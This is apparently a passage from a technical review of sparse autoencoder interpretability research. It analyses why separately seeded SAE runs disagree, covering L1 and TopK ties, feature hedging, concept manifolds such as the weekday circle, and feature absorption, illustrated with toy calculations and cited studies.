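$$a+b=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2\,\cos\theta}$$

For the point $(1,1)$ this gives:

| Directions (degrees) | Active latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| −30 and 120 | 2 | 5.46 |
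| −10 and 100 | 2 | 2.47 |
| 0 and 90 (true) | 2 | 2.00 |
| 20 and 70 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 26.6 and 63.4 | 2 | 1.49 |

The L1 penalty correctly rules out pairs of directions wider than the true one, but it also favors pairs that are too narrow. A narrower cone always has a lower penalty, for the same reason that a straight path is shorter than a detour. The pair with the lowest penalty that still reconstructs everything lies along the edges of the data, at 26.6 and 63.4 degrees, and its penalty is a quarter less than that of the true directions. Every run on these data has this same optimum, so well-trained L1 runs would agree almost perfectly even though each latent was 27 degrees away from the feature it stood for. The cosine between them would be 0.89, high enough to pass as a match.

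Spare latents make these directions even harder to pin down. A third latent at 45 degrees could reconstruct $(1,1)$ alone, with a total activation of 1.41. Suvorikova and colleagues give the general formula for this reduction, which also encourages absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Spare latents can represent combinations even when the features are independent. In *Broken Latents*, a blog post on toy models, an L1 SAE had eight latents for four such features, each present on 20% of inputs. It used one of the spare latents for a combination of two features, and the latents for those features didn't activate whenever both were present.

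A decoder bias, a learned constant vector that many SAEs add to every reconstruction, can restore the true directions. If the bias is $(1,1)$, the latents only have to reconstruct the remainder, which runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate. The true pair of directions spans the narrowest cone containing that remainder. But the bias is the same for every token, so it can't do this for features that are absent from most of the text.

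Examples in which each feature occurs alone also help pin down the directions. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ lie on the axes, so any cone that encloses them must cover the whole range from 0 to 90 degrees, and the narrowest such cone is bounded by the true pair of directions. If reconstruction had to be exact, one such example per feature would be enough. A real SAE trades some error for a lower penalty, so the frequency of these examples also matters. Turning both directions slightly inward lowers the L1 penalty on joint examples in proportion to the angle, but raises the error on solo examples only in proportion to the square of the angle, so the best angle is never quite zero. With feature strengths of 1, no decoder bias and a penalty weight of $\alpha=0.02$, it is about 1 degree when joint and solo examples are equally common, and about 7 degrees when joint examples are nine times as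 common.

### Why a generous k leaves the tie standing

With TopK, examples where only one feature is active rule out cones narrower than 90 degrees, such as run A's, but not wider ones. Directions at −10 and 100 degrees, for example, reconstruct $(1,0)$ exactly with 1.05 units of the first latent and 0.18 of the second, though the true directions need only one latent for that point.

A penalty on the number of active latents would raise the loss for using an extra one. TopK only caps the number at $k$, so an extra latent doesn't raise the loss if the total stays within the cap. If $k$ equals the number of features present on a token, using two latents for one feature leaves another feature without a latent, so the true directions give a lower loss. If $k$ is larger, the wide cones remain tied with the true one. Since an ordinary TopK SAE applies the same $k$ to every token, a value that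 suits tokens with many features will be larger than needed for tokens with few.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested how allowing an SAE the wrong number of active latents affects what it learns. Their synthetic data had 50 features with perpendicular directions but correlated occurrences, and about 11 were present at a time. They used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents (L0) over a batch of inputs instead of the number on each input. The SAE learned the true features with an L0 of 11, but mixed some of them together with an L0 of 18, though many latents were still correct.

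An L0 of 5 did more damage, affecting every latent, and for a different reason. Blending correlated features lets a few latents account for more of the input, so the correct dictionary does worse on the training objective. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. In a smaller test, they started training from the true features with L0 set to 1.8 instead of 2, and the SAE moved away from those features.

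Setting L0 too low should therefore affect agreement between seeds differently from setting it too high. If L0 is too low, training pushes every run away from the true features in a direction set by correlations in the data. If L0 is too high, the reconstruction loss doesn't favor any of the tied solutions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't match dictionaries between seeds, but one of their experiments fits this account. The SAE recovered the true features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. They suggest that a low L0 drives the SAE into a local minimum, while a high L0 exerts no comparable pressure.

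### Which co-occurring latents can an L1 dictionary keep apart?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general account of the L1 case. The theory drops the encoder and lets each code take its best possible value, so it describes what the objective rewards, whatever the limits of a particular SAE. It includes a decoder bias. Dorrell then asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change can lower its loss. For any two latents $j$ and $k$, the answer comes down to

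$$\min_{z_k=0}\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j}\;\le\;1-\cos\theta_{jk}\;\le\;\max_{z_k=0}\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j}$$

Here $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the decoder directions of $j$ and $k$, and $\bar z_j$ is the average activation of $j$ over all inputs. The minimum and maximum are over inputs on which $k$ is inactive.

If $j$ is never active without $k$, the ratio is zero on all of those inputs, and the condition can hold only if the two directions are identical. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that is active only when another, distinct latent is active, which also excludes pairs that always occur together. This rules out the true directions in the example above, provided that the pair is absent from some inputs. The narrow pair can satisfy the condition because one of its latents is inactive at each edge of the data.

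Solo occurrences raise the upper limit. If two perpendicular features are sometimes both absent, their pair of latents is stable as long as each feature appears alone at least once, at a strength no lower than its average over all inputs. Rare features can easily meet this requirement because their averages include so many zeros. Dorrell also finds that any finite penalty slightly mixes correlated features, so meeting the requirement does not make the latents exactly right.

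When Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on toy data, the dictionaries mixed the features only where the theory predicted. The condition also held in an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2, for all 14 million ordered pairs formed by about 3,700 of its more active latents. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a single token with $j$ active and $k$ inactive can be enough for a pair to pass. But the test can still detect violations, since 146 pairs failed when Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from four layers before the one it was trained on.

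Dorrell's theory rules out certain dictionaries for every fully trained L1 run, but several different ones may satisfy its condition, so it doesn't predict that two seeds will find the same dictionary. It also doesn't directly cover TopK, which has no L1 term.

### When every run learns the same blend

Researchers noticed early on that L1 SAEs might learn combinations of features instead of the underlying features themselves. Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this idea with inputs that each contained one of two "shapes" and one of two "colours". A small network compressed these four features into two dimensions, placing the two shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the two colours at opposite ends of the other. Anders and colleagues then trained five SAEs at each setting.

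In the first experiment, the shape and colour in an input always had equal strength. The SAEs mostly learned directions for shape–colour pairs, and only one of the five found any of the original features. Commenters objected that the pairs are the natural description of these data, because the data lie entirely on the diagonals of a square. Anders agreed. The five runs differed, but Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, pointed out that few of the SAEs had come close to the lowest possible loss. The differences therefore seem to come from failed optimisation rather than from the existence of several equally good solutions.

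In the second experiment the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the pairs even more consistently. One commenter attributed this to the diagonals being the principal directions of the data, but independent uniform strengths give the same variance in every direction. The L1 penalty explains it better. If the strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the original axes and 0.94 for the diagonals. Nearly all the runs made the same error because it lowered the penalty. The original axes would have the lower penalty if more than about 22% of inputs contained only one feature. Even without such inputs, the data fill a square whose sides run along the original axes, so a method that looked for statistically independent components could find them.

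Having too few latents can produce a shared error even without a sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave an SAE a single latent for two perpendicular features. The first was present on a quarter of inputs, and the second appeared only alongside the first, on a fifth of those inputs. Ideally the latent would represent only the first feature, but it also pointed partly towards the second. Its cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of that with the first. They call this feature hedging. The latent reconstructs both features imperfectly because this gives a lower average error than reconstructing one of them well.

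The statistics of the data determine how far the latent leans. With no bias, the best single direction for reconstruction is the main axis of the activations, measured from the origin. In this example, it contains 0.24 units of the second feature for each unit of the first. There is only one such axis, and the loss curves that Chanin and colleagues plotted for similar cases have a single minimum, so separate runs should show the same hedging. Their latents would match almost exactly, and each would have a cosine of 0.97 with the true feature, so the problem would be hard to detect by comparing the latents with each other or with the true feature.

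The blend depends on how the features are related. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the latent included a negative component of the second. When the two were independent, the latent matched the first feature. When they were only mildly correlated, a strong L1 penalty removed the blend, because a blended latent is also active on inputs that contain only the second feature, which increases the penalty. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly whether the correlation was positive or negative, as expected from the derivation for features that also occur alone.

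To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. As a control, they trained the original SAE on the same extra data, and they subtracted the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was large in narrow dictionaries and shrank as they grew, but was still present at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs showed more of it than L1 SAEs. The measure is indirect, since the old directions might also move because adding latents allows different sets of directions to span the same plane.

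### Do L1 runs agree more than TopK runs?

The derivation implies that when features often occur together and $k$ is large, L1 runs with different seeds should agree with each other more than TopK runs do, because the L1 penalty selects one cone and TopK doesn't. It also implies that TopK runs should agree less as $k$ grows.

Published comparisons of L1 and TopK dictionaries contradict one another, so they give the first prediction little support. If the L1 penalty does determine the directions of co-occurring features, other effects often outweigh this one. For example, some other effect must explain why L1 did so badly in Song and colleagues' synthetic test with as many latents as features, where TopK faced no tie of this kind.

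The results fit the second prediction better, since Paulo and Belrose found lower agreement at larger $k$, as did Lim and colleagues. Song and colleagues' Gemma dictionaries are the exception. They agreed best at the largest of the three values mentioned earlier, which a tie among rotated directions can't explain.

None of these studies varied how often features occur together, so they can't isolate the effect. A direct test would train several seeds of each design on synthetic data in which features occur alone less and less often. If the derivation is right, L1 runs should keep agreeing with each other while moving away from the true features. TopK runs with a generous $k$ should move away from both the true features and each other.

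## What if a concept is a curve or surface and not a direction?

A single concept can take up a plane or a larger space, just as two features that always occur together can. The standard example is the days of the week. In several language models, the activation vectors for Monday to Sunday lie around a circle in calendar order, so no single direction represents "day of the week". Researchers call such a curve or surface of activation vectors a feature manifold. Each latent adds only one direction, so an SAE needs several latents to describe a manifold. These latents can be arranged in many ways, and the arrangement may differ between seeds.

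### The circle of weekdays

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be two independent features, while a code with a separate axis for each breed of dog splits into features that never co-occur. A circle doesn't split into independent parts, because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. It doesn't split into parts that never co-occur either, because both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

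To find such features, Engels and colleagues clustered the decoder directions of existing SAEs. A sparsity penalty favours representing a circle with many latents, each close to one part of it, because nearly every point would need both latents if only two spanned the plane. The directions of these many latents are similar enough to form a cluster. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the ones for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, and all three ranked in the top 30 on a score for irreducibility.

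The circle also affects a model's answers. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

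### Do the points between the days mean anything?

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved structure for many other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Years lie along a helix, for instance, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. To test whether position on these shapes affects the model's output, they steered the model along them. For temperature, they averaged the activations in each of several temperature ranges, then moved an activation in small steps from one average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly as the activation moved.

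Smooth outputs don't prove that the model uses the points in between. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays. When they moved an activation around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, produced smoother changes. They also looked for anything the arcs between days might represent. Stating a time of day rotated the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, though neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle. In ordinary web text, the context shifted all seven days together and left the gaps between them empty.

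Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They tested only this concept, which is discrete to begin with, so temperature and colour may well be continuous. Seven clusters provide natural places to put the latents. A continuous, evenly filled ring has no natural place to put the first one, so the latents' positions can vary more from seed to seed.

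### A fixed group of latents or many tiles

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation vector as a sum of points, each from a different manifold. The number of latents needed to represent a manifold depends on its embedding dimension, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. One angle is enough to locate a point on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so its embedding dimension is two.

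An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension, reconstructs every point on it. Only the activations in the group change from point to point. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents are active on different parts of the manifold. Tiling has two forms. In shattering, the latents' regions barely overlap, and roughly one latent is active at each point. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold.

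Their main theorem gives conditions under which capture is guaranteed:

- The manifold lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, apart from an offset that a bias can absorb.
- The dictionary contains $k$ latents whose decoder directions span exactly that space.
- Every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, which is 1/3 for a circle.
- The SAE reconstructs the points on the manifold with a small error.

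An ideal sparse encoder using this dictionary then captures the manifold, with an error of about the same size.

The second condition assumes much of what one would want to prove, because the theorem doesn't show that training produces such a group. The third excludes tilings, since neighbours among eight evenly spaced latents on a circle have a cosine of 0.71. The ideal encoder, orthogonal matching pursuit, allows negative activations. Ordinary SAEs don't, so they need at least three latents to capture a circle around the origin. Runs could capture the circle perfectly and still disagree, because any two nearly perpendicular directions in the plane meet the conditions. The pair can therefore rotate freely, much as it can for co-occurring features.

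### How sparsity changes the result

To see which arrangement training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at nine values of $k$ from 3 to 25, and tested them on sums of points from four manifolds at a time. For each manifold, they selected as many latents as its embedding dimension and measured how much of its contribution those latents explained. This score peaked near $k=4$. At lower $k$, the SAEs split manifolds into fragments and used the same latents for unrelated manifolds. At higher $k$, many redundant latents were active at each point.

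A peak at $k=4$ is odd, because the embedding dimensions average about 2.6. Spanning four manifolds at once therefore takes about ten latents, and $k=4$ allows only one per manifold. Another of their measures, based on which latents are active together, separated the manifolds most cleanly at $k$ between about 8 and 16, which is closer to the ten needed. There seems to be a best range of sparsity, but the range depends on the measure.

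None of the five SAE designs tested on Llama-3.1-8B captured manifolds compactly. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past its embedding dimension, which indicates dilution. Individual latents responded to limited regions of the manifold. For example, most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, interprets these results the same way. It also describes work by Gurnee and colleagues on a counting task, where the model computes with a curved manifold that the dictionary breaks into discrete pieces.

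If a manifold is spread over many latents, one has to work out which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent as $s_i=1$ if it is active and $s_i=-1$ if not, and fit

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Bigr)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together (if positive) or to exclude each other (if negative), after accounting for the other latents. Within a group, capture should produce positive couplings, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The grouping therefore uses the strength of the coupling and ignores its sign.

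In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings separated the groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of joint activity. Cosines between decoder directions did not, which is a reason for caution about the clustering that Engels and colleagues used. Applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call it a workaround, because dilution produces mixed couplings that make groups hard to separate. Still, grouping latents this way would let researchers compare two runs manifold by manifold.

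### Two runs on one circle

Suppose that points fill a circle evenly around the origin and that each run places $n$ latents at equal spacing. Turning the whole set by any angle leaves the loss unchanged, so the seed determines the angle. The two runs differ most when one is turned by half a step, or $180/n$ degrees, relative to the other. The cosine between matched latents is then $\cos(180°/n)$:

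| Latents | Half a step | Matched cosine | Error with one active | L1 cost with two active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | 0.50 | 29% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.92 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 7.5° | 0.99 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

The error is the share of variance left when only the nearest latent is active. The L1 penalty is the average total activation when the two nearest latents exactly reconstruct each point on a circle of radius 1. Both fall as the tiling gets finer, so sparse training can favour tiling over capture.

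With four or more latents, every match passes the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, whatever the turn. Three latents can fall below it, but their matches average 0.83 if the turn is random. The cosines are higher if the latents share a component, as they would for the cone-shaped weekday data that Engels and colleagues found. When that component makes up half of each direction's squared length, the worst match for three latents rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

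The codes agree much less. Suppose there are eight latents, each active on the 45-degree arc closest to it. After a half-step turn, two latents in the other run split each arc, so each latent shares only half of its inputs with its match. This code overlap of 0.5 is the same for 24 latents or a thousand. If the two nearest latents are active at each point, the overlap is 0.75. On a circle of hues, one run might have a latent for orange where the other has one for the shades between orange and yellow. Their directions would be nearly the same, but a researcher who labelled them by their inputs would see two different concepts.

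In Nelson and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia, the dictionaries also agreed much better than the codes did. This gap is weak evidence for tiling, because a weak encoder was enough to produce the same gap on synthetic data with no manifolds.

If the days of the week are seven discrete states, the latents have less freedom to rotate. With one latent per day, a single active latent reconstructs each day exactly. Rotating the latents by half a step would put each day midway between two of them, and a single active latent would then miss 19% of the variance. Well-trained runs that devote seven latents to the days should therefore find the same seven. With only three latents, runs can differ again. Seven evenly spaced days are best divided into neighbouring groups of two, two and three, which can be done in seven equally good ways. Two runs whose groups were one day apart would match at a cosine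 similarity of only 0.62. The real days are unevenly spaced, which would favour some groupings over others.

### Has anyone tested this with different seeds?

Bhalla and colleagues say that manifolds can explain why dictionaries differ between runs, since several bases or tilings can represent the same shape equally well. The circle shows that this is possible. But they don't train the same SAE from several seeds and compare the results on a manifold.

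The closest they come is a comparison between SAEs of different designs. The decoder directions and the codes on random training data both aligned weakly. When they restricted the comparison to points on one manifold, the codes aligned strongly. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry but not the latents.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that manifolds cause the disagreement. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, any SAE that reconstructs a manifold well has to preserve its shape somewhere in the code, so some alignment is almost guaranteed. A comparison with random data also doesn't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of looking at a narrower set of inputs. Because the SAEs differ in design, their disagreement on individual latents is weak evidence of what changing only the seed would do.

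### What more dimensions change

On a circle, tiling can't produce many orphans. Higher-dimensional manifolds give the latents more room to miss each other. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on how many latents such a feature needs. Let a feature span $d$ dimensions, with vectors of length $t$ that fill at least a patch of the possible directions, and let at most $k$ latents be active on it at once. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, the number of latents needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

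$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

With one active latent, halving the error takes twice as many latents for a circle and, by this formula, at least 128 times as many for an eight-dimensional feature. With four active latents, the factor for the eight-dimensional feature falls to two, and with eight, a fixed basis reconstructs everything. The bound doesn't apply to a curve winding through eight dimensions, because the curve doesn't fill a patch of directions.

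An L1 penalty leads to extra latents even when a basis is available. The penalty shrinks every activation, which leaves a small error pointing diagonally between the basis directions. A latent in that direction can remove part of the error, and this lowers the loss by more than the added penalty raises it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction inside the feature's space lowers the L1 loss when the points are spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty isn't too large. They note that the proof doesn't cover TopK.

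A synthetic test of TopK SAEs measured how many latents accounted for 90% of a feature's reconstruction. With $k=64$, 16-dimensional features used about 32 latents. With $k=32$, the same kind of feature used 647, and reconstruction was worse. Four-dimensional features used about eight latents at both settings. The counts of 32 and 8 are twice the number of dimensions, as we would expect if the SAE had learned a basis with two latents per axis, one for each direction.

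Two runs can place such a basis at different angles. In $d$ dimensions, the direction furthest from every latent is the diagonal between the axes, which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt d$ with the nearest latents. This is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.5 in four and 0.25 in sixteen. In four, eight or sixteen dimensions, a single rotation can put every latent in one run at this minimum relative to the other run. A basis for a high-dimensional feature could therefore produce orphans with quite low cosines because it is free to rotate, rather than because of tiling.

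When two runs tile such a feature, most of the latents that fail to match are near misses. If each run scattered 647 latents evenly at random over the directions of a 16-dimensional space, about 60% of the latents in one run would have no counterpart in the other at a cosine threshold of 0.7, by my calculation from the geometry of the sphere. But the typical latent's nearest counterpart would have a cosine of 0.69, and about 95% of latents would have one above 0.6.

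The orphan latents that Paulo and Belrose found look different from what tiling would produce. Their cosine similarities formed a separate peak, well below that of the shared latents. If each run tiled the same curve or surface at a random rotation, intermediate similarities would fill the gap between the two peaks.

Cosines can be near zero if the runs place different numbers of latents on the same manifold. Suppose run A places eight latents on a circle and run B places four. One-to-one matching pairs four of A's latents with B's four and leaves the other four with unrelated partners from elsewhere in B's dictionary. Nearest-neighbour matching would reveal this, because each of A's eight latents is within 45 degrees of one of B's four. But in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two procedures select almost the same matched latents, so unequal numbers can explain only a few of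 the orphans there. Most orphans with very low cosines therefore need another explanation, such as a rotated basis in many dimensions (which a comparison of subspaces across seeds can detect) or a feature that one run didn't learn at all.

### How many latents does a manifold take up?

A manifold can also affect which other features an SAE learns. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. The total loss is then

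$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. An ordinary one-directional feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second, so if all features are of this kind, the best SAE learns the $N$ most frequent ones. On a manifold, each extra latent can keep reducing the loss slightly, and if the manifold is common enough, that small gain can outweigh learning a rare feature.

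Whether this happens depends on two exponents in the model. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features learned grows in proportion to $N$, the total number of latents. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so a growing share of the latents goes to tiling features that the SAE already covers. In one simulation with $\alpha=0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, only the most frequent feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features.

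In the best allocation, adding one more latent to the manifold reduces the loss by as much as learning the next feature. If $D$ is the number of features learned and $n$ is the number of latents on the manifold, this gives $D^{1.5}=n^{1+\beta}/\beta$. With nearly all of the 100 million latents on the manifold and $\beta=0.05$, roughly the value that Michaud and colleagues measured for spheres in six to eight dimensions, $D$ is about 2.9 million, and the features left out are the rare ones. Near this balance, moving some latents from the manifold to rare features hardly changes the loss, so different seeds could easily settle on different allocations.

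Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma models, the frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the slope as $-(1+\alpha)$, so these figures would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Both readings are uncertain because the frequencies of latents may not reflect the frequencies of the underlying features.

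Very fine tiling should also give many latents almost identical neighbours. In Gemma Scope, few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against circles tiled by more than about 25 latents each, but this test would not detect coarser tilings.

Their strongest evidence against runaway tiling comes from toy manifolds whose points vary in distance from the origin, as the weekday activations do. On a hollow sphere, where every point is the same distance from the origin, SAEs kept improving as latents were added, in some cases beyond 10,000. When the distances varied between 0.5 and 2, the improvement stopped at about $2d$ latents, the same basis solution that appears in Dalili and Mahdavi's counts.

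This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that, with enough latents, an L1 dictionary can reach its lowest loss by giving every ray of data its own latent. (A ray is a line of points running outwards from the decoder bias.) A thick ring has as many rays as a thin one, so the splitting should continue. The encoder, which Dorrell's theory leaves out, probably explains the difference. A ReLU latent is active only when the input's component along its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold, so it can't pick out the same narrow slice at every distance. For example, a latent that is active within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 1 is active within 61 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5.

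A TopK encoder doesn't have this problem because it selects latents by rank. If the encoder has no bias, doubling an input's length doubles every latent's score, so it selects the same latents at every length. Bhalla and colleagues' plots of the weekday space are consistent with this: TopK latents divide the space by angle, while L1 latents divide it along straight boundaries. Michaud and colleagues found that varied lengths prevent tiling, but they tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Their finding may not apply to most of the seed comparisons, which use TopK.

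## Can two runs describe the same concepts at different levels of detail?

Tiling divides a continuous concept among several latents, but SAEs also divide concepts with distinct subtypes. One dictionary may have a single latent for animals where another has latents for dogs, cats and horses. This is called feature splitting, and researchers usually see it when they compare a narrow dictionary with a wider one. In a related effect, feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. If the seed determined which concepts a run splits or absorbs, two runs could both describe the model reasonably well and still match poorly.

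### Why merging two concepts lowers the loss

Every dog is an animal, so an input that contains "dog" also contains "animal", but "animal" can occur without "dog". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. Suppose their directions $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and both features occur with strength 1. A dictionary with one latent for each feature needs two active latents to reconstruct the input $p+c$. If the dog latent has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ instead, it can reconstruct that input by itself, with the animal latent inactive.

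Chanin and colleagues prove that an L1 penalty favours this solution. They vary the degree of absorption $\delta$ from 0 (none) to 1 (full) with these weights:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on $p+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | $p-\delta c$ | $p$ | $1-\delta$ |
| Dog | $c$ | $c+\delta p$ | $1$ |

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the total activation on dogs falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The dog direction also gets longer, which standard training doesn't allow. With its length held at one, the total is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE too.

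The child doesn't have to occur with the parent every time. In a toy test where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the general latent stayed active on inputs containing both, but at only two-thirds of its usual strength.

Absorption makes two runs disagree only if one absorbs the parent and the other doesn't, or if they absorb different things. Dorrell's condition rules out a latent that is active only when another one is, so every fully trained L1 run has to merge or split such a pair, and runs that do this in the same way will match.

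If only one run's dog latent absorbs the parent "animal", the two runs' dog latents have a cosine of 0.707, which barely passes the usual threshold of 0.7. If the parent were 3% stronger than the child, the cosine would drop to 0.697 and the pair would fail. When parent and child are equally strong, the merged latent is also equally close to the other run's animal and dog latents, so it could match either. A dog latent that had absorbed both "mammal" and "animal" would have a cosine of only 0.58 with a plain dog latent.

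### Six animals and three latents

When an SAE has too few latents, more of what it learns depends on the random seed. Suppose there are six equally common kinds of animal, and each input contains one kind. Each input is the sum of a shared animal direction and a direction for its kind, and all seven directions are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE without a decoder bias has three latents for these inputs and can use only one at a time. It has to sort the six kinds into three groups, and the best latent for each group points towards the average of that group's inputs.

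Counting one input of each kind, a group of $m$ kinds leaves a squared error of $m-1$. Three groups therefore leave $6-3=3$, a quarter of the total squared length, however the SAE divides the kinds. There are 90 ways to divide them, and all have the same loss. Run A might learn dogs, cats and a group of four farm animals, while run B learns three pairs. Their cosines would be:

| | B: dogs and cats | B: horses and sheep | B: goats and cows |
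|---|---|---|---|
| A: dogs | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A: cats | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A: horses, sheep, goats and cows | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One-to-one matching assigns A's farm-animal latent to one of B's farm-animal pairs. Only one of A's other two latents can match "dogs and cats", so the other is left with 0.58 and becomes an orphan. The successful matches are also misleading, because "dogs" and "dogs and cats" count as the same latent even though "dogs and cats" is active on twice as many inputs.

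Unequal frequencies break these ties. Leaving out an independent feature raises the loss by its frequency times its squared strength, and in *Broken Latents* an SAE with five latents for 20 such features learned the five for which this product was largest. Well-trained runs should learn the same features when these products are far apart, but in a long list of concepts, the products near the cut-off are very close. If frequency falls with rank to the power 1.5, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, the 10,000th and 10,100th features differ in frequency by only 1.5%. Learning one instead of the other barely changes the loss, so the starting weights can determine which one a run learns.

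### "Starts with S" and "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using spelling, where the parents and children are known in advance. The token "short" always starts with S, so "starts with S" is its parent. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the letter from the activations. Then they looked for the SAE latent closest to each letter's probe.

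In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, a single latent picked out words starting with S quite well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of that word activated instead, and switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. This "short" latent had taken over the first-letter information, since switching it off no longer had a significant effect once Chanin and colleagues removed the part of it that lay along the direction of a probe for words starting with S.

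The absorbed part was small. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it compensated by activating about five times as strongly. A "short" latent with no S component would have a cosine of 0.99 with this one. The same holds for most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found, which had probe cosines of 0.05 to 0.15. Two runs could therefore differ on whether "short" absorbs its first letter, and their decoder directions would still be nearly identical. The difference would appear in the codes, where the general latent would fail to activate on different words in each run.

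The SAEs also split letters between latents without absorption. One had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which Chanin and colleagues regard as harmless because both are easy to find and label. Absorption is worse because inspecting the general latent doesn't reveal that it fails to fire on "short".

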